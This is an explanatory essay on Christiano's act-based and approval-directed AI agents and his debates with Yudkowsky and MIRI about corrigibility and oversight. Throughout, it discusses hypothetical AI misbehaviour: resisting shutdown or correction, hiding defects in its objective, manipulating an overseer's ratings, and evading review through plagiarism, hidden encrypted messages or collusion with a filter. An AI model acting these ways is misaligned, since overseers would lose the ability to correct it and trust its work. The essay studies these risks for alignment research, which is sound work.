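# Paul Christiano's act-based agents: AI that serves its users' short-term preferences

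## From approval-directed to act-based agents, 2014–2016

An act-based agent is an AI system that chooses each action according to what its overseer would want it to do now, and pursues no long-term goal of its own. The overseer is the person, possibly helped by AI assistants, whose judgement guides the agent. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), developed the idea in blog posts from late 2014 onwards. He began with the approval-directed agent, which takes the action it expects its overseer would rate highest after thinking it over. About a year later he adopted the name "act-based" for a wider class that includes approval-directed agents.

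### Goals, genies and sovereigns

Christiano was looking for an alternative to the goal-directed agent, a system that picks actions by how well their expected consequences serve its goal. Most people who thought about AI safety at the time took such agents for granted and asked how to give them the right goal. A mistake in the goal could be very harmful, because a capable agent with a long-term goal has a reason to protect that goal from change. The *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, illustrates this with a robot whose only objective is to clean a house. If the robot can work out that it cleans nothing while switched off, it has some incentive to resist being switched off or reprogrammed, even if nobody designed it to protect itself.

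Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) point out in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that programmers who discover a defect in a system's objective will want to repair it. By the same logic, a system that understands this has an incentive to hide the defect, since a system with a new objective is unlikely to achieve the old one. All four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded.

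The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already distinguished two kinds of powerful AI. A "sovereign" pursues long-term goals in the world on its own. A "genie", which Yudkowsky also calls a task-directed AGI (artificial general intelligence), carries out limited orders one after another. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page on a wiki that Yudkowsky helped to found, argues that a genie might be easier to make safe. It can question its user before and during a task, and it needs only as much power as the task demands. Its makers also have to convey only what counts as, say, curing cancer without killing patients, which is probably simpler than conveying everything people value. The drawback is moral hazard, because the users retain control of a very powerful tool.

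Christiano's agents are much closer to the genie than to the sovereign. The important difference from the genie, in his view, is that a genie asks for its short-term objectives, while an act-based agent mostly predicts what the person would say if asked. He considered the genie's approach impractical because it requires a human in every medium-term or long-term decision.

### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano posted the original proposal on 1 December 2014, and it survives on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. In it, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly his human overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

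On 28 November 2015, by the date that Taylor and colleagues give, Christiano restated the rule more formally in the essay preserved as Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*. Let V(a) be the extent to which the human operator would consider action a good, upon reflection. The two designs then look like this:

- Approval-directed: choose the action a that maximises V(a).
- Goal-directed: choose the action a that maximises the expected value of U(future), given a.

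Both rules maximise a function, but U ranks whole futures, leaving the agent to work out which action leads to the best one, while V ranks the actions themselves. Consequences still matter under V, because Hugh should rate an action higher when he expects it to have better consequences, but they matter only as far as he can foresee them.

This approach has a drawback, which Christiano stated at once. In chess, one would like Arthur to play good moves, but he plays the moves that Hugh would think good, so the quality of each decision is limited by whichever of them is less able. The approach is still useful to Hugh, mainly because his ratings are hypothetical. He can oversee many Arthurs at once without doing any of the rating himself. The hypothetical Hugh can also take hours over a choice that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second, and he can judge very small decisions, such as which branch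 of the game tree to explore next rather than which move to play. Christiano thought that billions of small decisions, each backed by that much thought, could add up to a system much smarter than Hugh.

How to write V into a program depends on what the program can already do. If the system answers questions in ordinary language, one can ask it how Hugh would rate a, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The deadline is short because a person who reflects for a very long time may change his priorities or become convinced that he is living in a simulation, whereas a few hours at a desk are close to normal life. If the system handles only exact mathematical statements, one needs a formal definition of reflection. Christiano had sketched some but was hesitant about them.

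The hardest case is a system that learns only from examples. At each time step, Arthur uses a model to predict Hugh's approval of each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. Arthur updates the model whenever Hugh enters a rating. Christiano called this approach promising but would not have used it where the stakes were high. He later decided it was the closest case to real systems, which developers train end to end.

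The strongest reason to prefer V to U is that the judge needs to know less. Scoring a future "upon reflection" means evaluating billions of years of history and societies as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers, whereas a judge can score an action well enough to guide an AI by knowing only what the AI knows. Christiano gives the example of an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. With enough reflection people could find out which, but Hugh only has to judge which box is more likely to hold it, given Arthur's evidence and at least as much time to think as Arthur has. If he can do that, Arthur does as well by predicting Hugh's judgement as by predicting where the diamond is.

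The overseer must also have access to everything the agent has learned. If Arthur has seen the diamond go into box B, and the Hugh whose rating he predicts has not, Arthur may pick A. Providing that access is a heavy demand once the agent is very capable, but a far smaller one than judging the whole future. So Christiano concluded that people could actually carry out this modest kind of reflection, with help from AI systems, and use their verdicts as training data. In his words, that took the scheme from "very speculative" to "something we could literally build today."

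### Ratings that mislead

Hugh can also cause problems by knowing more than Arthur. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Crossing is the best action unless the bridge would collapse, so its expected rating is 0.99, compared with 0.01 for waiting. Arthur therefore crosses, despite a 1% chance of being killed.

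Arbital preserves two remedies. Hugh can give the top rating to the action that was best given what Arthur knew, so that a lucky crossing earns nothing. Or he can let his ratings reflect how good or bad the outcomes are, with a very bad score for a collapse and a small penalty for needless caution. Christiano gave no figures for this, but it is easy to supply some. Let a safe crossing earn 1, a collapse 0, needless waiting 0.995 and justified waiting 1. Then:

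- Crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
- Waiting: 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.99505

With these numbers, waiting is slightly better, but only while the penalty for needless caution stays below about 0.0101, roughly 1/99 of the penalty for a collapse. Hugh therefore needs to know roughly how uncertain Arthur is before he can set the scale. Christiano recommended using both remedies together and added that they work better when Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and why.

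A different worry is that Arthur might manipulate Hugh instead of doing the task. The usual comparison is with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that maximises reward with unlimited computing power. Such an agent has a strong incentive to seize control of whoever gives out the reward. Christiano claimed that Arthur has no such incentive, even when Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh types in.

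In his example, action X would cause Hugh to raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. If Hugh would ordinarily rate X 0.5 and Y 0.6, then after X he would rate them 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that maximises its next reward does X, because it would get 0.7 for X and 0.6 for Y. Arthur compares only the expected ratings of the two actions, using the same beliefs about Hugh's state for both. Y is rated 0.1 higher in either state, so Arthur does Y. This requires Hugh to rate actions that Arthur did not take as well as those he did.

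This example is relatively easy to handle because X raises every rating equally. Christiano conceded that influence that reverses Hugh's ranking is harder to deal with. Suppose, using made-up ratings, that the normal Hugh gives 0.9 to doing nothing and 0.1 to hacking his mind, while the hacked Hugh gives the opposite. If p is the probability Arthur assigns to Hugh's being hacked by the time he rates, then doing nothing scores 0.9(1 − p) + 0.1p and hacking scores 0.1(1 − p) + 0.9p. Hacking scores higher whenever p is above one half. But p is largely a belief about what Arthur himself will do. If Arthur expects to hack Hugh, he therefore gives hacking the higher score and does it, which confirms his expectation.

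Christiano thought this self-fulfilling belief differed from a built-in drive to seize the controls, and that the main danger now came from outsiders who might displace Hugh and enter their own ratings. He relied on two further protections. Each action would be too small to contain a whole attack, and the rating would be defined as the one Hugh would give if the action had not happened. Both seem sensible, but they mean that the rule "take the highest-rated action" does not secure Hugh's judgement by itself, and that much depends on how the designer sets up the ratings.

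### Is the agent still goal-directed inside?

To predict Hugh's ratings well, Arthur has to make many internal choices about what to calculate and what to look up. If he runs a calculation because it will improve his prediction, he is still pursuing a goal in his internal choices. Christiano raised this problem himself in 2014 and thought it was probably the most important question for further work.

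Christiano proposed that the agent, Arthur, also choose its internal steps by how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate them. Arthur runs a calculation, for example, because Hugh would rate that step highly. In the notation of the 2015 Arbital essay, each internal decision i has its own function Vᵢ, which ranks the possible steps as V ranks outward actions. The alternative is to choose every internal step for what it adds to V(a), the score of the action the agent finally takes.

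The two designs behave differently when Hugh makes mistakes. An agent whose every step aims at the highest V(a) may well find and take an action that Hugh would rate highly only because he misunderstands it. An agent that needs Hugh's approval for each step would first have to take a step like "look for actions Hugh misjudges", and Hugh would not approve of that. This safeguard depends on Hugh rating the inner steps sensibly, and he can misjudge those too. They are more numerous than outward actions and much further from his experience. Christiano stated explicitly that approved steps add up to approved behaviour if Hugh is coherent.

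The agent also cannot apply the rule to every step of its own computation. A program moves data from one register to another because that is its next instruction. It could not first check whether Hugh approves, since the check itself involves moving data. Christiano accepted this and replied that the same is true of goal-directed systems. Both designs ultimately rely on instructions and rules of thumb that somebody chose because they tend to produce the right behaviour.

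By 2015 he was also less worried about the alternative design, in which every inner step serves V(a). A faulty notion of goals inside the agent could do real harm only if it caused irreversible trouble while the agent was choosing a single action. The best example he could think of was extortion, though he did not take it very seriously. Someone might threaten the AI's memory-management unit into forgetting a critical fact by running many copies of the unit in settings that reward forgetting.

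Others doubted that anything had changed. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the proposal as building systems that "maximize approval for their actions", and the disagreement is over the word "maximize". Rice, in *Possibility of act-based agents*, separates two doubts. One is that an agent which maximises approval still maximises something, and so might try to trick its overseer into giving approval. The other is that the best way to predict an overseer may involve creating goal-directed processes inside the agent, which could eventually overpower the outer layer.

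Christiano's main reply to the doubt about trickery was that Arthur searches over individual actions, not sequences of them. Brainwashing Hugh would presumably take many steps, and each would have to earn high approval on its own. Rice observes that this depends on what counts as one action, and Christiano sometimes counts even "help me stay in control" as one. He had less to offer against goal-directed processes inside the agent. He pointed to overseers much smarter than the agent in training, and to techniques for good worst-case behaviour, which researchers had yet to develop.

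He also changed his mind about which methods could produce such an agent. In 2014 he doubted that a black-box search, which tries out many candidate agents and keeps those that behave well, could produce one. An agent that maximises reported approval in tests might not do so elsewhere, just as humans don't reliably pursue reproductive fitness even though evolution selected them for it. In a later note he wrote that black-box search or gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, could probably yield approval-directed agents after all, and he made it a priority to show how or to find out exactly what prevented it.

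### The wider class

Approval was only one way to tie an agent to what its user wants done next. Christiano gave the whole family a name in the short essay preserved as Arbital's *Act based agents*, and credited "act-based" to Yudkowsky. The exact day is uncertain. Christiano, in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, an index of his posts, lists the essay next to the one of 28 November 2015, and Christiano last edited that index on 2 February 2016, so the winter of 2015–16 is the likely date. The family has three members, as Arbital records:

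- An approval-directed agent takes the action its user would most approve of.
- An imitation learner takes the action its user would tell it to take.
- A narrow value learner takes the action its user would prefer it to take.

Suppose a user has a bug in a program. An approval-directed agent submits the fix that the user would rate highest on review, and an imitation learner writes the fix that the user would have dictated. A narrow value learner infers that the user wants this bug gone without new ones in its place, and looks for a fix that achieves that. In ordinary cases, all three may produce the same code. All three attend to the user's short-term preferences, meaning what the user wants done next, including things wanted as a means to something else.

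Christiano distinguished narrow from ambitious value learning in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. An ambitious value learner learns what a person wants for the very long term. If the person died tomorrow, it could carry on without them, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the sort of civilisation people would have wanted. Over months and years, it might pursue very different aims from the person's own if it calculated that these would better serve the person's deeper values. A narrow value learner learns more immediate goals, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anybody. It may correct mistakes the person would recognise, but it does not pursue different aims for the person's own good.

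Ambitious learning requires answers to questions on which people are unsure or inconsistent, such as how to weigh one's own welfare against other people's, or which creatures matter. Christiano pointed out that nobody knew how to solve that problem even with unlimited computing power. He argued that narrow learning would still be useful when people eventually want AI to make plans far better than their own, because short-term preferences cover more than they seem to. People already want to remain in effective control of their AI systems, to acquire resources, and to understand the world and their own preferences better. A narrow learner can use all its abilities to pursue these aims while leaving the ultimate purpose to its users.

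Christiano acknowledged that the boundary is blurred. Someone watching a machine play chess may prefer castling to the other moves. The same person would rather not lose the bishop, wants to win the game, hopes the win will earn the research team some respect, and, more broadly, wants a fulfilling life. People can also have preferences narrower than the move, about single steps in the reasoning that produces it. Many things change along this scale, and Christiano did not claim to know which change matters or at what point errors become dangerous.

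Christiano did claim that agents near the narrow end tolerate errors about what people want. Even a very crude model of human beings is enough to predict that a user would not approve of being killed, order it, or prefer it. He pictured the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape. An agent that starts from a wrong interpretation near the right one will still do things like ask the user what to do and refrain from manipulation, and those habits lead to correction. Developers therefore only need to land somewhere in a "massive crater" of good-enough behaviours around the right one.

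In the earlier essay's simpler version, an apathetic Hugh rates actions carelessly and the resulting agent is slack. It does not vigorously pursue a distorted version of his values, and Hugh will soon notice the problem unless he has approved of actions that hide it. Unlike the cleaning robot, which has a reason to defend any mistake its makers built into it, Arthur has no goal to defend. Even whether he stays approval-directed depends on Hugh's approval. So do subtler design choices that a goal-directed agent might never revise, such as the theory of rational choice or the starting assumptions built into the system.

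The picture of the crater is an intuition, and these essays contain no proof or experiment to support it. It assumes that realistic errors leave an agent somewhere near the right interpretation, an assumption Yudkowsky disputed. It is most persuasive for gross harms that any passable model of a person would rule out, and less so for harms that the user would not recognise.

Christiano admitted that all act-based agents share the drawback of having only as much foresight as their users, though he thought this was partly why they are robust. They can act wisely only if the user is wise, roughly an intellectual peer of the machine. He thought this was more achievable than it sounds, because the user can take days to evaluate a decision that the AI makes in seconds, delegate the evaluation to people they trust, and get help from other act-based agents. He also thought the arrangement had to work,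 at most, until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it was then, and he saw little point in planning beyond that.

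## The dispute with Yudkowsky and MIRI, 2015–2017

Yudkowsky doubted that a rough model of what people want would keep a powerful agent from doing harm. He and Christiano argued about this in comments on Arbital in late 2015. Yudkowsky preferred a "genie", an AI that leaves long-range thinking to the people who give it orders. As he understood it, an act-based agent would do that thinking itself to predict which short-term strategies people would approve.

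Christiano thought that waiting for actual orders would add little safety and take a great deal of human effort. To make a medium-term decision well, people would have to consult AI systems, which would in turn need people to make further medium-term decisions. The human effort required could therefore grow exponentially, which is much worse than, say, a hundredfold increase. He also doubted that a genie could avoid predicting people, since an order like "do no harm" is of little use if the machine can't predict what its user would call harm.

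### The pseudo-genie

To make the disagreement precise, Christiano proposed a way to convert any genie that behaves safely with human involvement into what he called a pseudo-genie. Whenever the original genie would consult a human or give one the chance to intervene, the pseudo-genie does so only with a small probability. Otherwise, it predicts the human's response and behaves as if it had received it. For example, if a genie renovating a house would ask the owner before knocking down a wall, the pseudo-genie might ask one time in a hundred and otherwise act on the answer it expects.

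He made two claims about this system, which Arbital preserves:

- Weak claim: the pseudo-genie will not fail catastrophically unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie fails catastrophically.
- Strong claim: if the human behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie will not fail catastrophically unless it makes a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong, or the original genie fails catastrophically.

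The weak claim is nearly true by definition, since a pseudo-genie that predicts every answer correctly does what the genie would have done. It gives little assurance by itself because, as Christiano granted, even the best predictor is sometimes wrong. The strong claim matters more because it would make ordinary mistakes survivable. Christiano set aside one exception, in which the AI comes to believe that it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the human. Its predictions could then be absurd.

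Yudkowsky (2015) replied on 31 December that the weak claim seemed true "so long as nothing goes wrong", and listed some things that might go wrong. People might answer the hundredth question differently if they had not seen the previous 99. The pseudo-genie might show its user different things than the genie would have, or find new ways to steer the user's answers. He added that the claim holds only if catastrophes exclude "mindcrime", meaning harm to conscious beings that the AI creates by simulating people in detail.

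He still thought they mostly agreed on the weak claim. If a genie could reliably predict all the orders it would receive, converting it would probably take much less work than building it had. But he expected most genies worth building to be unable to make such predictions at the most critical moments, so the conversion would usually fail then.

### Mistakes that only people find obvious

The strong claim depends on what counts as an obvious mistake. Yudkowsky imagined ten barrels that a human can look into and an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The AI then predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The human is appalled because red is nothing like white, but "red" was a reasonable guess from the evidence the AI had.

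The hidden contents stand for parts of human judgement that past examples don't settle, such as what people ultimately value or how they respond to blackmail. An AI can reason well from everything it has observed and still, in some new and critical case, make a prediction that any person would find ridiculous. Yudkowsky saw this as the reason to keep humans in the loop.

Christiano described a more concrete version of the worry in a comment on Arbital. A system that studies people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, and then fill in the details with values or a theory of rational choice that differ from theirs. It might then predict that its users would approve of an action that kills them, because that action scores highest by those standards. Christiano agreed that the issue was whether this prediction looks comically bad only because humans are good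 at predicting humans, but he held that even a crude model of people would avoid this mistake.

Christiano gave a further reason in *Corrigibility*, an essay of 10 June 2017. He argued that predicting from a description of a plan whether it misleads somebody is easier, for any kind of mind, than inventing a strategic deception. An agent clever enough to devise the deception should therefore recognise it. This is a good answer where deception is the danger, but it helps less with the tenth barrel, where nobody is deceiving anyone and the AI lacks the relevant example.

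Yudkowsky also worried about small errors adding up. Suppose a human would say something important in about one of every 100 rounds of instructions. In any single round, the human most likely won't say it, so a pseudo-genie that always acts on the most likely response would leave it out of all 100 rounds, which could be catastrophic. Sampling responses in proportion to their probability would only partly solve the problem. If the chance is 1% in each round and the rounds are independent, there is still about a 37% chance that the remark never comes up in 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

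Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that a human who has said nothing for 99 rounds is very likely to speak in the hundredth, so omitting the remark by then would be a large and noticeable error. He answered that a system with only partial knowledge of people might well make that error. He added that there might be no final round, just a gradual decline over a million simulated rounds.

Yudkowsky suspected that the underlying difference was temperament. He thought building a smarter-than-human AI that doesn't kill you on the first try was at least as hard as building a space shuttle, which blows up if one O-ring is at the wrong temperature. He believed Christiano did not share his feeling that enough minor faults add up to "automatic death". In his reply on Arbital, Christiano agreed that they gave different odds of disaster. He attributed this to different views about humanity's competence,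 the likely speed of AI progress and the nature of the safety problem. He thought their practical disagreements came more from different approaches to research.

### Plans that people approve by mistake

Christiano's main defence was that mispredicting people would not cause the catastrophe he and Yudkowsky both feared, in which an intelligent system pursues alien goals. A machine that misreads its user will for a while do things the user doesn't quite want, and Arbital records that Christiano put this in the same category as other errors about the task. He asked whether Yudkowsky really expected a pseudo-genie to predict that its user would issue instructions leading to the user's own death. A cautious design could also screen out any instruction with a 1% chance of provoking a vigorous objection. He thought this filter would catch most bad instructions, provided that nothing was optimising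 plans to get past it.

For early genies, Yudkowsky's answer was yes. For later ones he raised a different objection, that an action could be fatal without any prediction error. A powerful search through possible plans might find one that would kill the overseer but that he would approve by mistake. An agent that chose this plan would have predicted his approval correctly. Yudkowsky wrote that if Christiano had a useful design that could kill people only through false beliefs, it would be "a full in-principle solution to Friendly AI", but Yudkowsky had not seen one. He expected that he would find a fatal plan in each version of the proposal, and that Christiano would add a feature each time to rule it out.

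Christiano replied that he was claiming much less. He assumed a safe genie and argued only that its makers could then remove most of the human involvement, which was "like one step of ten" in his approach. If people approve a fatal plan when the genie actually asks them, the original genie has failed, and both of his claims allow for that.

This is a fair defence of the pseudo-genie, which carries out an instruction that it predicts, but not of the approval-directed agent, which searches for whatever action would get the highest rating. Christiano had said earlier in the exchange that approval might raise extra concerns. He later argued in *Corrigibility* that an agent considering an action precisely because it is manipulative can easily predict that the overseer would object. That argument does not cover a plan that rates highly because everyone, including the agent, has overlooked what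 is wrong with it.

Ryan Carey made a related point in a comment on Arbital. Carey accepted that actions close to good ones may also be good if the agent draws them from the range of things humans do. But Carey argued that an optimising agent is more likely to find strange, extreme actions that nobody foresaw, some of which could be catastrophic. Carey mentioned quantilizing as an alternative. As Taylor and colleagues explain it, a quantilizer ranks its possible actions by their probability of success and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%.

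To see why this is safer, suppose one in a million human-like actions is catastrophic. Even if every catastrophic action ranks in the top 1%, a random choice from the top 1% has only a one in 10,000 chance of being catastrophic. An optimiser that always takes the top-ranked action would choose a catastrophic one whenever it ranked first. According to Taylor and colleagues, the hard part is finding a range of actions that is safe to draw from at random and whose top 1% will still probably complete the task.

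### "Paint all the cars pink"

Yudkowsky wanted AI systems that depend less on predicting people. His example on Arbital was a genie that makes a burrito. The genie needs to avoid unnecessary side effects and report any large effects it expects, so that the user can check them, but it doesn't need to predict what humans would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. Yudkowsky warned that a naive version would end with the whole universe rearranged to minimise "impact". He still thought this approach would more likely than not be a lot easier than building an AI that could judge harm well enough to need no checking. Christiano was sceptical that it was easier.

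The same disagreement came up over the instruction "paint all the cars pink". Yudkowsky listed problems to solve before a genie could carry out such an order safely, such as keeping its side effects small and making it stop once the cars were pink instead of filling the universe with pink cars. In a comment preserved on Arbital, Christiano treated the order as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve. He argued that the user's judgement would depend on most of the problems on Yudkowsky's list as well as on getting the cars painted. If humans reject plans with huge side effects, the agent can learn to avoid them.

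Christiano had several reasons for trying learning first. He thought it was an empirical question which safety considerations are hard to learn, and he hoped Yudkowsky would at least agree about that. Framing a vague philosophical issue as a learning problem also turns it into a precise technical problem. Future researchers will have better learning algorithms, so researchers today should concentrate on whatever learning cannot solve. Finally, hand-coding had a poor record in AI, and even probabilistic reasoning now looked like something agents should learn for themselves. He was willing to consider something like Yudkowsky's approach later, once researchers knew which parts of the learning problem were especially hard and important.

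Yudkowsky worried that nobody could settle the question before it mattered. If simple learning systems went wrong, Christiano could say that more predictive power would fix them, and Yudkowsky was not sure the world would last long enough to find out. If they learned a concept perfectly, Yudkowsky could say that the test problems were too similar to the training problems. Christiano could then reply that a superintelligence would generalise better, but the experiment would not have tested that assumption. Yudkowsky also put more weight on understanding how a system works before using it, though he did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

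I find Yudkowsky's point about testing persuasive as a warning about the limits of small experiments, but it also applies to his own proposal.

 A hand-built measure of impact would also have to work in situations that its designers had never been able to try.

### MIRI's assessment in 2016

MIRI built part of a research agenda on Christiano's approach. Two of the eight topics that Taylor and colleagues proposed in 2016, imitating humans and overseeing AI systems, owed a great deal to him. They thanked him for many of the initial ideas. Other topics, such as limiting side effects and pursuing goals without going to extremes, were closer to Yudkowsky's programme.

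They thought a plausible goal for an AI system was to act as a trusted person would after taking time to think. If the system optimised this goal correctly, the result should be no worse than if that person had the AI's abilities. But a careless definition of the goal might give the system an incentive to operate on the person's brain to better predict what they would do. Imitation might also scale badly. To imitate an engineer designing a new jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be much harder to build than learning engineering.

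Their main concern about approval was whether the overseer can tell good work from bad. Suppose an AI writes novels and a human rates them. Even an AI less intelligent than the human might get away with plagiarism, because copying a novel and disguising the wording is easier than detecting the copy. Encrypted messages would be even harder to detect. An AI that produces pictures of cats could hide them in the image data, and an overseer without the key would have no effective way to find them, however intelligent it was.

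Christiano had suggested that the AI submit a report with each action, such as a list of the books a novel borrows from. Taylor and colleagues thought this worth studying but did not know what form the report should take, since it must also expose kinds of cheating nobody has thought of. This is a serious difficulty for approval-directed agents because it arises even when the agent predicts the overseer's ratings perfectly.

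Jessica Taylor also wrote an account of the disagreement between Christiano and MIRI. She described it as a choice between aligning "messy" AI, such as systems produced by gradient descent, and developing AI on clear theoretical principles. She found the intuitions on both sides at least somewhat compelling. She thought narrow value learning made alignment look much more hopeful, since an agent that serves people's present wants might not need the correct theory of rational choice, which people may not have yet either. In her view, MIRI was wary mainly because the idea seemed vague and making it precise might bring back the old theoretical problems. She expected narrow value learning to avoid those problems and suggested testing this with toy models of agents that have narrow values but no proper utility function.

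### Corrigibility and the basin of attraction

By 2017 Christiano had a fuller argument for why small errors need not be fatal. *Corrigibility* concerns agents that help their overseers notice and correct mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. He began with a benign agent, one that optimises only in accordance with its overseer's preferences. If the agent is also act-based, it follows the overseer's short-term preferences, which include wanting the agent to be corrigible. So if the overseer is generally unhappy with how corrigible the agent is, the agent has made a mistake in modelling those preferences.

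An act-based agent switches off when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer prefers that, so it needs no special incentive to shut down. Such incentives are difficult to get right. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that is rewarded for shutting down when humans want it to, and so has a reason to make them want it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that almost all AI systems would protect their goals from modification. Christiano thought act-based agents were generally an exception, because the overseer also has preferences about whether the agent protects its goals.

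All of this assumes that the agent predicts the overseer reliably. Christiano thought that even a fairly inaccurate model would predict that someone pressing an off button wants the machine off, or that people don't want to be lied to. He expected predictions to improve as agents became smarter, so developers would see well in advance whether the predictions were good enough. But he made this argument mainly about situations like those in training. To address failures in other situations, he suggested adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system misbehave and train it on them.

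An agent that shares its overseer's long-term values may be much less dependable, because it accepts correction only as a means to those values. If its version of them differs slightly from the overseer's, it has a reason to resist correction. *Corrigibility* applies this argument to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a machine tries to maximise human values that it has to infer. If the machine infers values even slightly different from those the person would settle on after reflection, the two can become adversaries. Taylor and colleagues had a similar concern about machines that defer to people out of uncertainty. If such a machine became wrongly confident that humans ultimately value the sensation of pleasure, it might start gathering resources to put as many people as possible on opiates.

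Christiano extended his earlier picture of a crater into an argument about how AI systems change over time. Most agents prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences persists. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only approximately, it knows the overseer would want the approximation to improve. Many slightly wrong starting points therefore lead to the same acceptable outcome, which Christiano called a broad "basin of attraction". He compared successive AI systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam, from which they could fall at any moment.

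The argument again requires the agent, and each successor it helps design, to predict reliably what the overseer would count as an improvement. Christiano acknowledged that some small changes to a mind would undoubtedly make it stop being corrigible, and that designers would have to make such changes unlikely. He described the argument as "not at all formal", and it includes no estimate of how wide the basin is.

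What Yudkowsky called the hard problem of corrigibility rests on the intuition that a simple central principle underlies all corrigible behaviours. Christiano responded at the end of *Corrigibility* that he shared this intuition and took it to mean that corrigible behaviour is easy to learn. Yudkowsky would not rely on the principle unless people could write it down and check it. He thought an AI might seem corrigible while it was less capable than humans, then reconsider the principle once it became more intelligent and behave in extreme or unforeseen ways.

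Christiano expected humans to supervise the steps of the agent's reasoning, and corrigibility to become part of how it reasoned rather than an explicit principle that it could later reinterpret. He thought people could already write code that was reasonably likely to solve the problem, though they couldn't know that it would. He gave roughly even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems. He granted that learned corrigibility is vulnerable to failures of the learning, so it does not adequately protect against an unreliable predictor.

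## Iterated amplification and a clearer definition, 2015–2019

Even with a perfect predictor, an act-based agent is only as wise as the overseer whose judgement it predicts. Christiano proposed letting the overseer's abilities grow along with the agent's. In an essay preserved on Arbital as *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, he observed that a weak agent can oversee a slightly smarter one by thinking for a long time. That agent can then oversee one that is smarter still, and so on until technology, rather than the overseer, limits the agent's abilities.

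The Arthur and Hugh design needs almost no change to do this. While Hugh decides how to rate an action, he can consult another copy of Arthur. He oversees that copy too, and can consult Arthur again while he does so. In principle this is an infinite regress, but in training it unfolds gradually. At first Arthur is little help and Hugh judges mostly alone. Arthur improves as Hugh's ratings accumulate, so Hugh has more capable help with later ratings.

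### Proposals and challenges

Christiano turned this into a protocol with two learning algorithms, A and B, in Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*. Each time the system has to act, it goes through these steps:

1. A proposes an action. With probability 99%, the system takes it at once.
2. In the other 1% of cases, B reviews the proposal. If B lets it pass, the system takes the action and B receives 0.
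3. If B challenges the proposal, the human operator judges both the proposal and the challenge. She may call on any number of further approval-directed agents for help.
4. She pays A +1 or −1 depending on whether the proposal seems good, and pays B +1 or −1 depending on whether the challenge was appropriate.
5. The system takes no action, and A makes a new proposal.

Arbital's copy has lost the percent signs, but 99 and 1 fit Christiano's own summary, in which the system takes most actions without review.

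If B thinks the operator will uphold a challenge with probability q, its expected reward for challenging is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is positive only when q is above one half. A receives a score only after a challenge, but it learns to make each proposal as if it will be scored. The operator's assistants use the same protocol, and as an added precaution B reviews every proposal they make.

That precaution is practical only if B challenges few of the assistants' proposals, because each challenge requires another judgement. Christiano gave no figures, but suppose each judgement draws on 20 proposals and B challenges 2% of them. Each judgement then leads to 0.4 further judgements on average, and the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7. If B challenges 5%, each judgement leads to one more on average, and the expected total is infinite.

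Christiano thought that success depended on three things:

- Explicability: AI systems can explain why they want to do something nearly as well as they can choose what to do, and the explanations are rigorous enough to tell correct actions from incorrect ones.
- Efficacy: with help from other approval-directed agents, the operator can evaluate proposals as if she were as smart as those agents.
- Soundness: the learners cannot find ways to undermine the evaluation itself, such as a useless action that nobody can fault, or one that compromises the operator's judgement as soon as she looks at it.

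Each of these has to work with limited feedback. Explicability requires a system to learn to behave well from feedback on its explanations alone. Efficacy requires the operator and her assistants to learn to evaluate explanations with no outside source of truth. Soundness allows partial feedback, since the operator can watch for attacks on the evaluation and correct them, but this does not help against an attack that is catastrophic the first time.

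Christiano acknowledged that these were hard. It is much simpler to train a drone on how well it flies than to build one that can explain to a person why a particular motor command was right. He had also dropped one of his safeguards, a slightly less intelligent filter that screened the learners' output before the operator saw it. He had realised that A and B might implicitly communicate with the filter, so nobody could rely on its limitations, and he called this a possible "bad omen of surprises to come".

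### From ALBA to iterated amplification

In 2016 Christiano set out a more explicit scheme, ALBA, for training a reinforcement learner, a system that learns from rewards. A human oversees the first agent. That agent, given more time or run as many copies, becomes a more capable overseer that trains the second agent, and so on. Christiano also wrote code for the scheme and posted it as *alba* under the name paulfchristiano. The code used mocked-up AI capabilities because it was meant to specify exactly how the system would work. He noted that the scheme still had "deal-breaking problems".

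A critique also titled *ALBA* questioned whether an agent can stay "aligned" as its capacity increases. A reward function might match human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones people can think up, but a more capable agent may bring about circumstances nobody thought of, where the match could fail. Christiano agreed that it was reasonable to doubt whether his abstractions made sense, and that his whole approach might well break down there.

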